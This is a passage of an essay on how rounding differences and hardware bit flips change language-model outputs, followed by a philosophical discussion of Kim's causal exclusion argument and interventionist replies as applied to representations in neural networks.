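In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) studied a related effect by comparing models that used the KV cache with the same models recomputing everything at each step. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in different orders, and in FP16 they always produced different texts. Switching to FP32 removed the changed tokens. To locate the effect, they patched activations of the running sum from one procedure into the other, but this typically recovered less than 1% of the difference. Patching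 all the layers at once increased the difference on average.

Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that the KV cache carries the difference. This is plausible, because patching the running sum at the current token leaves the vectors stored for earlier tokens unchanged. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, and a patch can fail for other reasons. Patching the stored vectors directly, as Chu and colleagues did for batch size, is a better test. Chodavarapu and Xu also describe rounding errors as accumulating across positions, whereas Chu and colleagues found no build-up before the first changed token. Both could be right, because the two studies compared different procedures and used different number formats.

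### Flipping one bit

Rounding usually changes only the last bits of a number, but cosmic rays or ageing hardware can flip any bit. Researchers imitate such faults by flipping a chosen bit in software during a test run. The effect depends mainly on which bit flips. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which flipping the top exponent bit of an FP32 number multiplied it by $2^{128}$, from about 0.2 to about $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Flipping the last fraction bit would have changed it by about one part in ten million.

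Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to individual chip instructions, in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The share of runs that crashed or produced at least one different token was 21.7% with one flip per run and 85.6% with eight. They also flipped bits at chosen positions, 500 times each, numbering the positions from 0 (the last fraction bit) to 31 (the sign).

| Bit flipped | Runs with changed text and no crash |
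|---|---|
| 0 to 12 (low fraction bits) | under 1% in every model |
| 16 to 28 (upper fraction bits and most of the exponent) | 0.3% to 1.15% |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | up to 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2 |
| 31 (sign) | far below bit 30 |

Crashes were spread more evenly across bit positions, and flips in bits 0 to 12 still caused them in about 17% of runs. Many instructions handle memory addresses rather than the network's activations, and in an address a low bit can matter as much as a high one.

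Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults directly into the activations and weights of three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on thirteen tasks. A single random bit flip lowered average accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. But in one FP16 model, flipping the top exponent bit lowered accuracy on a set of yes/no questions from 84% to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

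In the same study, models recovered from flips best with integer formats, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Exponent bits may explain this order, since flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by $2^{16}$ in FP16 but by $2^{128}$ in FP32 and BF16. FP32 and BF16 have the same number of exponent bits, but these make up a quarter of the bits in FP32 and half in BF16, so a random flip is less likely to hit one in FP32.

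Where and when the flip happens also matters, but less. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the fault was in the last three or four layers, where few later layers remain to correct it. The differences were small. For one model, accuracy was 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in earlier layers and 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in the last three. A flipped weight can also do more damage than a flipped activation, because the model uses the weight again for every token. On one set of programming tasks, faults injected during prompt processing lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2% when they were in activations and to 38.2% when they were in weights.

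With enough flips, the computation fails completely. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped each bit of a model's weights with a probability between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-4}$. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so this range runs from an average of 0.1 flips to 11 million. As the probability rose, the failures on mathematics problems changed from faulty reasoning to mixed languages and answers that stopped early, and then to strings of meaningless tokens. On programming tasks, faulty logic was the main failure up to a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about 110 flips in a model of that size. At higher probabilities, all the failures were meaningless tokens. At the lowest rates, most runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would contain no flipped bits, so some of the faulty reasoning that Wen and colleagues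 counted was probably the model's ordinary mistakes.

These studies suggest that the effect of a hardware disturbance depends on its size. Most physical variation changes an activation slightly or not at all, and the text stays the same. A small change can still alter the text when two plausible tokens were almost tied. A flipped top exponent bit can produce a number so large that it overwhelms everything added to it, and the text can then change even when one token was well ahead of the others.

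### When a different answer is also a wrong one

A changed token often leads to a different but equally good answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often the new answer is worse. They gave Qwen3-8B many requests that began with the same instructions, whose keys and values the server stored once and reused. Then they flipped one bit in one stored value, repeated the requests and compared the answers. When they repeated the requests without a flip, every answer was the same.

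The table gives results for flips of the top fraction bit, which change a number by between a quarter and a half of its value. It includes only answers that were correct before the flip.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

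Flipping the sign bit gave similar results. The tasks probably differ because their answers differ in length and form. Long reasoning contains many near ties, so it changes often, but a different wording can lead to the same conclusion. A trivia answer is a few words long, so it rarely changes, but when it does, the new words often give a different answer. The 59% is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable rewordings. When Yamamoto and Matsuura judged the answers themselves, the share was 47%.

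Changes and harm also occurred on different questions. Answers with a small margin somewhere were the most likely to change, while flips mostly did harm where the model was already unreliable. To predict harm, Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question from the undisturbed model and counted the wrong ones. On the trivia task, all the harm occurred on the 11% of questions with at least one wrong sample.

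Some answers change even without a hardware fault. When the only difference was which inputs were processed together in a batch, 11% of the programming answers changed, close to the 13% for a flipped bit, but none became wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning, 1.5% of answers became wrong, compared with 3.8% after a bit flip.

In a fourth task, which instructed the model to refuse medical questions, flipped bits caused rare but potentially serious failures. For 11 of the 30 stored values tested, flipping the top fraction bit led the model to make a medical claim after the required refusal. This happened in 12 of 2,670 responses, all to just two of the requests.

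Rounding matters more on harder problems. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on a 30-problem mathematics contest, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 percentage points (nearly three problems) in BF16, 6 points in FP16 and zero in FP32. An apparent difference between two models can therefore come from the machines and batch sizes used to test them.

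### Altering a representation or bypassing it

A flipped bit that changes "Paris" to "Rome" may have altered the network's representation of the city, or it may have left that representation intact and changed the answer by another route. One such route is the final step, which turns the running sum into logits. Among faults that altered a component's output, Chai and colleagues found that faults in this step changed the text most often, in at least 18% of cases for one model. A fault there occurs after every layer has run, so it can't act through an earlier representation. Another route is a faulty address, which can make the chip write a correct number to the wrong place. Faulty addresses caused 11% of the 200 silent text changes that Chai and colleagues traced.

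Other faults do act through activations. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates a damaged weight by comparing a model's activations with those of a clean copy, since the two start to differ at the damaged layer. Without a clean copy, it can still find the layer by multiplying each layer's contribution to the running sum by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and looking for an unusually large effect on the model's error. Restoring the weight, or scaling down the damaged layer's contribution, recovers much of the lost performance. This is good evidence that the damage acts through that layer's output, but that output may represent the wrong city or just be noise.

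Patching could tell these cases apart. One test restores the affected activation in the faulty run to its value from a clean run. Another copies into a clean run only the change the fault caused along the directions that represent the city. Researchers would first have to find those directions in runs without faults.

| How the flip changes the answer | Activation restored in the faulty run | Only the city directions changed in a clean run |
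|---|---|---|
| It alters the representation of the city | "Paris" returns | "Rome" appears |
| It damages the activation in some other way | "Paris" returns | "Paris" stays |
| It bypasses the activation | "Rome" stays | "Paris" stays |

These are the results to expect if the flip has only one effect and no backup mechanism interferes. The fault-injection studies above didn't test particular representations this way. Even a positive result would not settle whether the flipped bit and the representation compete as causes, since both would be on the causal path to the answer.

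The first test can give a wrong result when the fault persists. A flipped weight affects every token, and a flipped value in the KV cache affects every later token that uses it. Restoring a single activation would leave the fault's other effects in place, so the flip would wrongly seem to bypass the representation.

If "Queens" and "New York City" are almost tied, a tiny change to nearly any activation could decide between them, so restoring an activation may bring back the original token even if that activation represents nothing relevant. A fair comparison would add random changes of the same size to the same activation. If those changes switch the token about as often as restoring the activation does, the restoration result shows only that the model was close to a tie.

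## Whether the representation or the hardware state is the cause

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" on two kinds of chip. The chips have different circuits and add numbers in different orders, so their physical states differ throughout the run. On each chip, researchers patch the model's representation of the city from Rome to Paris, and the answer changes to "Paris". They conclude that the representation caused the original answer. But someone with a full physical description of either chip could have predicted the output from charges and voltages alone. If the chip's physical state is enough to produce the output, there may be nothing left for the representation to cause.

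The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known version of this argument, about minds and brains. It relies on two relations between a higher-level state and a physical one, realisation and supervenience. A physical state realises a representation if having the representation on that machine consists in being in that state. Different physical states can realise the same representation, as on the two chips. A representation supervenes on the hardware if it cannot change unless the hardware's state changes too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* compares supervenience to a dot-matrix printout of the Mona Lisa, where the dots determine the picture.

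### Kim's argument, premise by premise

The encyclopedia presents the problem as four principles that seem plausible one by one but inconsistent together. For the model's answer, they are:

- Causation: the representation of Rome causes the output.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The output is a pattern of charges that encodes "Rome", so some earlier physical state was enough to produce it.
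- Distinctness: the representation is not identical to the physical state. The first chip's pattern of charges is absent from the second chip, but the representation is present on both.
- Exclusion: an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

If Completeness, Distinctness and Exclusion are true, and the output isn't overdetermined, then Causation is false. The representation is then epiphenomenal, meaning it has causes but no effects.

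The phrase "at the same time" in Exclusion allows for causal chains. The word "Colosseum" in the prompt and an activation in layer 15 can both be sufficient for the output "Rome", because one leads to the other. But a representation exists at the same time as the hardware state that realises it, so the exception for chains doesn't apply.

One response is to deny Distinctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes philosophers who split pain into pain-for-humans, pain-for-octopuses and so on, each identical to one kind of physical state. Similarly, Rome-on-the-first-chip could be identical to a state of that chip. The two chips would then no longer share a representation, so a patching result on one would not be direct evidence about the other. A subtler version identifies only each instance of the representation with a particular physical state, which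 lets the two chips share a type of representation. Critics reply that we can still ask whether that physical state caused the output because it represented Rome or because of its electrical charges.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument applies to every property that different physical systems can realise, including those in biology and geology, and not just to mental properties. In a neural network, the output of an attention head is a list of numbers, which the chip's charges realise just as they realise the representation. If Exclusion rules out the representation as a cause, it also rules out the head, the activation and the program. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Others answer that it only shows how much needs explaining.

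### Why this differs from ordinary overdetermination

In ordinary overdetermination, such as when two assassins shoot the same victim, the causes are independent and either one alone would have produced the effect. With two redundant groups of neurons, a researcher can test this by removing one group at a time and checking whether the output stays the same.

We can test the representation without the first chip's exact hardware state, because the second chip has the same representation in a different hardware state, and the answer is still "Rome". We can't run the reverse test, because the representation supervenes on the hardware state, so the first chip can't be in that state without having the representation.

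A representation always accompanies the hardware state that realises it, so it would be no coincidence if both caused the same output. This answers the usual objection to widespread overdetermination, which is that two separate processes would have to produce the same effect every time by an incredible coincidence. Some philosophers therefore accept both as sufficient causes and call the overdetermination harmless. Accepting both means rejecting Exclusion, because Kim's exception covers only independent causes.

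Bassi (2013), in *Interventionism and the Exclusion Problem*, argues that Kim's argument assumes a cause produces its effect and is sufficient for it. Exclusion seems plausible on this assumption, because if the charges already produce the output, the representation seems to add nothing. If a cause is instead something one could change in order to change the effect, both levels can contain causes. Most replies to Kim start from some version of this second idea.

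### A cause in proportion to its effect

A trainer teaches a pigeon, Sophie, to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red or because it was scarlet? According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher Stephen Yablo holds that "red" is at least the better answer, and in this case the only true one. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

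Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, turns this into a test. One candidate cause $x$ screens off another, $y$, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had $x$ occurred without $y$. A cause $c$ is proportional to its effect if it meets two conditions:

- No part of $c$ screens it off.
- $c$ screens off everything that it is part of.

"Part" has an unusual meaning here. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, because guzzling is drinking plus something else. Likewise, representing Rome is part of being in the first chip's exact physical state.

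The first chip's exact state fails the test because one of its parts screens it off. If the model had represented Rome in some other physical state, it would still have answered "Rome". "Representing some Italian city" also fails, because it leaves out which city the model represented. If the model had represented an Italian city other than Rome, it might have answered "Milan". "Representing Rome" meets both conditions.

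A cause need not screen off every rival, only those related to it as part and whole. Yablo calls the stricter demand superproportionality and argues that almost nothing would meet it. The logits, for example, screen off the representation, since "Rome" would still have been the answer if its logit had been highest for some other reason. By that standard, the representation would be no cause even if hardware were not a competitor. Yablo makes a rough calculation in which any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. With $n$ candidates, the chance that they all eliminate one another is

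$$\left(1 - (1/4)^{\,n-1}\right)^n,$$

which is 56% for two candidates and 94% for four.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) rejects the comparison with colours, arguing that physical states don't stand to mental ones as crimson stands to red. One of its reasons is that a specific property can't fall under more than one general property in the way this relation requires. A chip state that realises both a representation of Rome and a representation of English would seem to break that rule. This weakens the claim that the representation is literally part of the chip's state. But even if realisation is nothing like the relation between crimson and red, there is still a fact about whether the system would have given the same answer under a different physical realisation.

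List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, treat causation as difference-making. Roughly, a state causes an effect if the effect occurs when the state does and doesn't occur when the state doesn't. The first chip's exact state doesn't meet the second condition, because if it had been slightly different, the chip would most likely still have represented Rome and answered "Rome". The representation meets both conditions, because without it the answer would have been another city. On this account, the higher-level cause can exclude the physical one, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

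This reversal depends on the effect being insensitive to how the hardware realises the representation. If a small physical change that preserved the representation would have changed the answer, the exact hardware state would matter. List and Menzies conclude that whether an exclusion principle holds is contingent, so philosophers cannot settle it for every case in advance. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, shares their suspicion of Kim's idea of causation but thinks they give too much importance to the difference between sensitive and insensitive cases.

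For computers, we can at least measure this. In the bit-flip experiments, changing low fraction bits rarely altered the text, which is direct evidence that most small physical differences don't affect most answers.

### Can anyone change the representation alone?

The definition of a proper intervention causes a separate problem. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that Woodward's original definition makes it impossible for a supervening state to cause what its physical basis causes. Applied to the chip, the argument has five steps:

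1. If the representation causes the answer, some possible intervention on the representation changes the answer.
2. That intervention must not affect the answer by a route that bypasses the representation. This is Woodward's condition M2.
3. Because of supervenience, any change to the representation also changes the hardware state.
4. The hardware state causes the answer, and this route bypasses the representation, since realising something is not the same as causing it.
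5. No intervention on the representation can therefore satisfy M2, so the representation doesn't cause the answer.

Every patching experiment is an example of step 3. A researcher who copies in an activation writes new bits to memory, and the circuits operate on those bits. If the argument is right, patching has never shown that a representation causes anything.

Baumgartner shows that it is too permissive to leave the hardware off the list of variables and apply M2 only to the rest. If researchers left air pressure off the list, a barometer's needle would appear to cause storms. The definition needs an exception for realisers that doesn't also cover common causes.

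Under Woodward's amended definition, an intervention on $X$ may affect $Y$ through $X$ or through whatever $X$ supervenes on, but by no other route. Researchers must still hold other causes fixed, but not the realisers of $X$ or $Y$. Air pressure doesn't realise the position of a barometer's needle, so researchers must still hold it fixed when they intervene on the needle. A chip's charges do realise the representation, so patching counts as an intervention as long as it has no other side effects. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, traces exclusion arguments to a mistake about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that a realiser is not a confounder, because changing the higher-level variable involves changing its realiser.

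The best argument for the exception comes from cases where nobody would want the stricter rule. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol, so no one can raise the total while holding both components fixed. It would be absurd to conclude from this alone that the total has no effect on heart disease. Similarly, a drug trial can't vary the drug while holding its chemical composition fixed, and no researcher concludes from this that the drug does nothing.

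*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) reaches a similar result by a different argument. Weslake requires that one could set the variables in a causal model in any combination, so if the hardware state fixes the representation, no model can contain both. In a model with the physical variables, the hardware state is sufficient for the answer. In a separate model with the representation, changing the representation changes the answer. Weslake then rewrites M2 so that it forbids bypassing routes only in models that contain the variable under test. Both models can then be correct, so exclusion is false, and a sufficient physical cause doesn't rule out a higher-level one.

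This still rules out some things as causes. Suppose a researcher's notes label a feature "Rome". Someone could change the label without changing the chip's state, so a causal model can include both as separate variables. Changing the label while holding the chip's state fixed doesn't change the output, so the label isn't a cause. Weslake makes the same point about a soul that could vary independently of the brain. If the brain's state is sufficient for an effect, the soul doesn't contribute to it.

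Weslake also finds a complication that applies to language models, because what a state represents may depend on things outside the chip. If another city had been called "Rome" throughout history, a language model trained in that world might contain exactly the same activations and give the same answer, but arguably the activations would represent the other city. The chip's present state then doesn't determine the representation by itself, so one causal model can include both. In that causal model, changing the representation while holding the chip's state fixed doesn't change the answer. In a different causal model, which holds the history fixed, changing the representation requires changing the chip's state, so the answer changes too. Under Woodward's theory, something is a cause if it is a cause in at least one suitable causal model, so the representation still qualifies. Weslake accepts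 that interventionists can give this reply but thinks it reveals a limitation of their theory.

### Whether any experiment could separate the two levels

Baumgartner doubts that examples such as cholesterol apply to minds. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its components, while the philosophers in this debate think mental states are more than physical ones. If they are right, the physical state might be a genuine rival cause that an experiment has failed to control for.

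How much this matters for a network depends on which two levels one compares. An activation is the number that certain bits encode, and the number format defines exactly how they encode it. This closely matches the cholesterol example, so there is little reason to treat the bits and the activation as rival causes. The link between activations and a representation of Rome is less secure, because no format or code defines the representation and researchers have to find it by experiment. Even so, people who claim to have found a representation in a network don't usually mean something beyond the activations and how the network uses them.

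Baumgartner's later objection is harder to answer. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, report that in 2018 Baumgartner accepted the amended definition for the sake of argument. He objected that if an intervention may act through both the representation and the hardware, a changed answer doesn't show which one caused the change, because the change would look the same if only the hardware had any effect.

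Running the model on the second chip changes the hardware state but keeps the representation, and the unchanged answer shows that the physical differences between the chips didn't matter. But this test can't show whether the cause is that the model represents Rome or that the chip is in one of the many physical states that realise a representation of Rome, because these two conditions always hold together. No possible measurement could show which is the real cause, so an engineer loses nothing by leaving the question open. A philosopher who thinks that only one of them can be the real cause needs a non-experimental argument.

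Gebharter and Sekatskaya present what they consider the strongest version of the exclusion argument. It doesn't assume Completeness or rule out overdetermination, and it never puts the two levels in the same list of variables. Their solution is to weaken supervenience, so that a physical state fixes only the probability of a higher-level state. In their example, there are two mental states, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and four physical states:

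| Physical state | Probability of $m_1$ | Probability of $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $p_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $p_3$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $p_4$ | 0 | 1 |

The mental state can now change from $m_1$ to $m_2$ while the physical state remains $p_1$. This makes a clean intervention on the mental state possible in principle, and Baumgartner's step 3 fails. Gebharter and Sekatskaya compare this to how views of causation have changed. Philosophers long took causation to be strict, but many now accept that it can be probabilistic.

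If $p_1$ is physically sufficient for a physical effect, such as a movement, then changing $m_1$ to $m_2$ while $p_1$ stays the same cannot alter that effect. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this and say we can either give up Completeness or hold that mental states affect only other mental states.

Their proposal also fits the two chips poorly. The same bits, read by the same code, always give the same activation, and it is hard to see what could make that activation represent Rome on three runs out of four and Paris on the fourth. If its meaning did vary while the chip stayed the same, the natural explanation would be some difference outside the chip, as in the world with another Rome. Picking tokens at random doesn't help the proposal either, because it affects which token the program picks without changing how the bits relate to the representation.

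### Programs and electrons

Computers are a useful test of these arguments because people designed every level of them. Ellis and Drossel (2019) argue in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* that programs control which transistors carry current and when. Loading a different program on the same machine changes how electrons flow. The same program can also run on many kinds of hardware. Java programs, for example, run on any machine with suitable translating software, and programmers can write one sorting procedure in dozens of languages. Ellis and Drossel conclude that the effective cause at the lower level is the whole class of physical states that do the same job, rather than any single state.

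They go further and deny Completeness, arguing that physics determines the outcome only together with the program, the data and the people who chose to run them. The evidence doesn't support this. Loading a different program also changes the charges in the computer's memory, so a full physical description already includes the program. The experiment of swapping programs supports Causation but is compatible with every movement of every electron having a sufficient physical cause, so Exclusion is still the premise to reject.

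In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define what makes a higher level of a system self-contained, without changing the physics. In their example, a computer runs `c = a + b`, and the value of `c` depends on `a` and `b` but not on details such as the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level causally closed if interventions on its variables are enough to guarantee specific outcomes for other variables at that level, and say that a system runs software when it has such a level.

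A related condition concerns prediction. Let $X_t$ be the detailed physical state at time $t$, and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$ be a simplified description of it. The higher level is self-contained for prediction if the physical details add nothing to what its own past already reveals:

$$P(Z_{\text{future}} \mid X_{\text{past}}) = P(Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}}).$$

Chip designers work hard to make the level of bits closed. A transistor of the type Ellis and Drossel describe conducts when its gate voltage exceeds a threshold, so two voltages well above the threshold have the same result. The level of bits is therefore closed unless something such as a cosmic ray intervenes. The level of activations is closed if its description includes the number format and the order of addition. A level that describes only what the model represents is usually closed, but not when two tokens are nearly tied,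 because two runs can then represent the same things and produce different words.

Closure shows that the higher-level state is sufficient for the outcome. This doesn't directly refute Kim, who never denied that the hardware state is sufficient too. But it does give a reason to care about the higher level, because someone who knows only the higher-level variables can predict and control what happens at that level, and knowing the charges as well would not help.

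Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives the hardware a much more important role. It holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states. The program that the system runs doesn't matter in itself, so two chips could run the same model, produce the same text and still differ in whether they are conscious. The theory also has its own exclusion rule. Of all the overlapping ways to divide a physical system into parts, coarse or fine, only the one with the most integrated information counts. Unlike Kim's rule, this one can select a coarser description of the hardware over a finer one.

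*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels that might matter for consciousness, including behaviour, computation and intrinsic causal structure. In its illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The result depends as much on which level one thinks is critical as on how one interprets the evidence.

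In the theory, a system's causal structure is meant to explain what it is like to be that system. The question about "Rome" is what would have changed the text, and the theory's view of hardware doesn't settle that. Someone who accepts the theory may say that only the hardware has real causal power, but they should still expect that patching the representation would change the answer and that replacing the chip would not.

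### Two answers with causes at different levels

In the Thinking Machines experiment, the order of addition decided whether a model placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens" or "New York City". Suppose that the model represented the birthplace the same way whichever answer it gave, and that the two continuations were almost tied, while "Rome" had a comfortable lead over "Paris". The table shows the output to expect in both examples after each change.

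| Change | Answer "Rome" | Answer "New York City" |
|---|---|---|
| Different voltages that encode the same bits | "Rome" | "New York City" |
| Order of addition from another run, same representation | "Rome" | "Queens" |
| Different representation, same order of addition | "Paris" | Another place, such as "Boston" |
| Proportional cause | The representation of the city | The order of addition |

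The representation is the proportional cause of "Rome" rather than "Paris", because the answer stays the same under both changes that leave the representation in place. It is not the proportional cause of "New York City" rather than "Queens", because the model had the same representation on the runs that gave the other answer. The order of addition made the difference in that case. The exact voltages are too specific to be the proportional cause of either answer. Even for the second, different circuits could add the same numbers in the same order and get the same rounding error.

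The second answer also shows that one output can have causes at two levels. The representation explains why the model named a place in New York rather than Boston, and the order of addition explains which name it used. Some philosophers answer Kim in the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief causes someone to hail a cab. The belief's content explains why the movement was a hailing, and its physical properties explain exactly how the arm moved. A critic can object that the physical properties also cause the hailing, because they cause the movement that realises it. The hailing would then have two sufficient causes again, so defenders of this reply still need a reason to think that two dependent causes are harmless.

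The exclusion problem arises only between the representation and the complete physical state that realises it. The order of addition doesn't realise the representation, and an engineer can change either while keeping the other, so ordinary experiments can measure the effect of each.

Many answers fall between these two examples. If "Rome" leads by 4 logits, no ordinary rounding difference can change the answer. If it leads by 0.02, some orders of addition may change the answer while the representation stays the same. A claim that an answer is insensitive to the hardware must therefore specify which physical changes it covers. An answer that is the same for every order of addition may still change if a cosmic ray flips the top exponent bit of a number. But that flip may also destroy the representation, in which case the hardware state is not the only thing that has changed.
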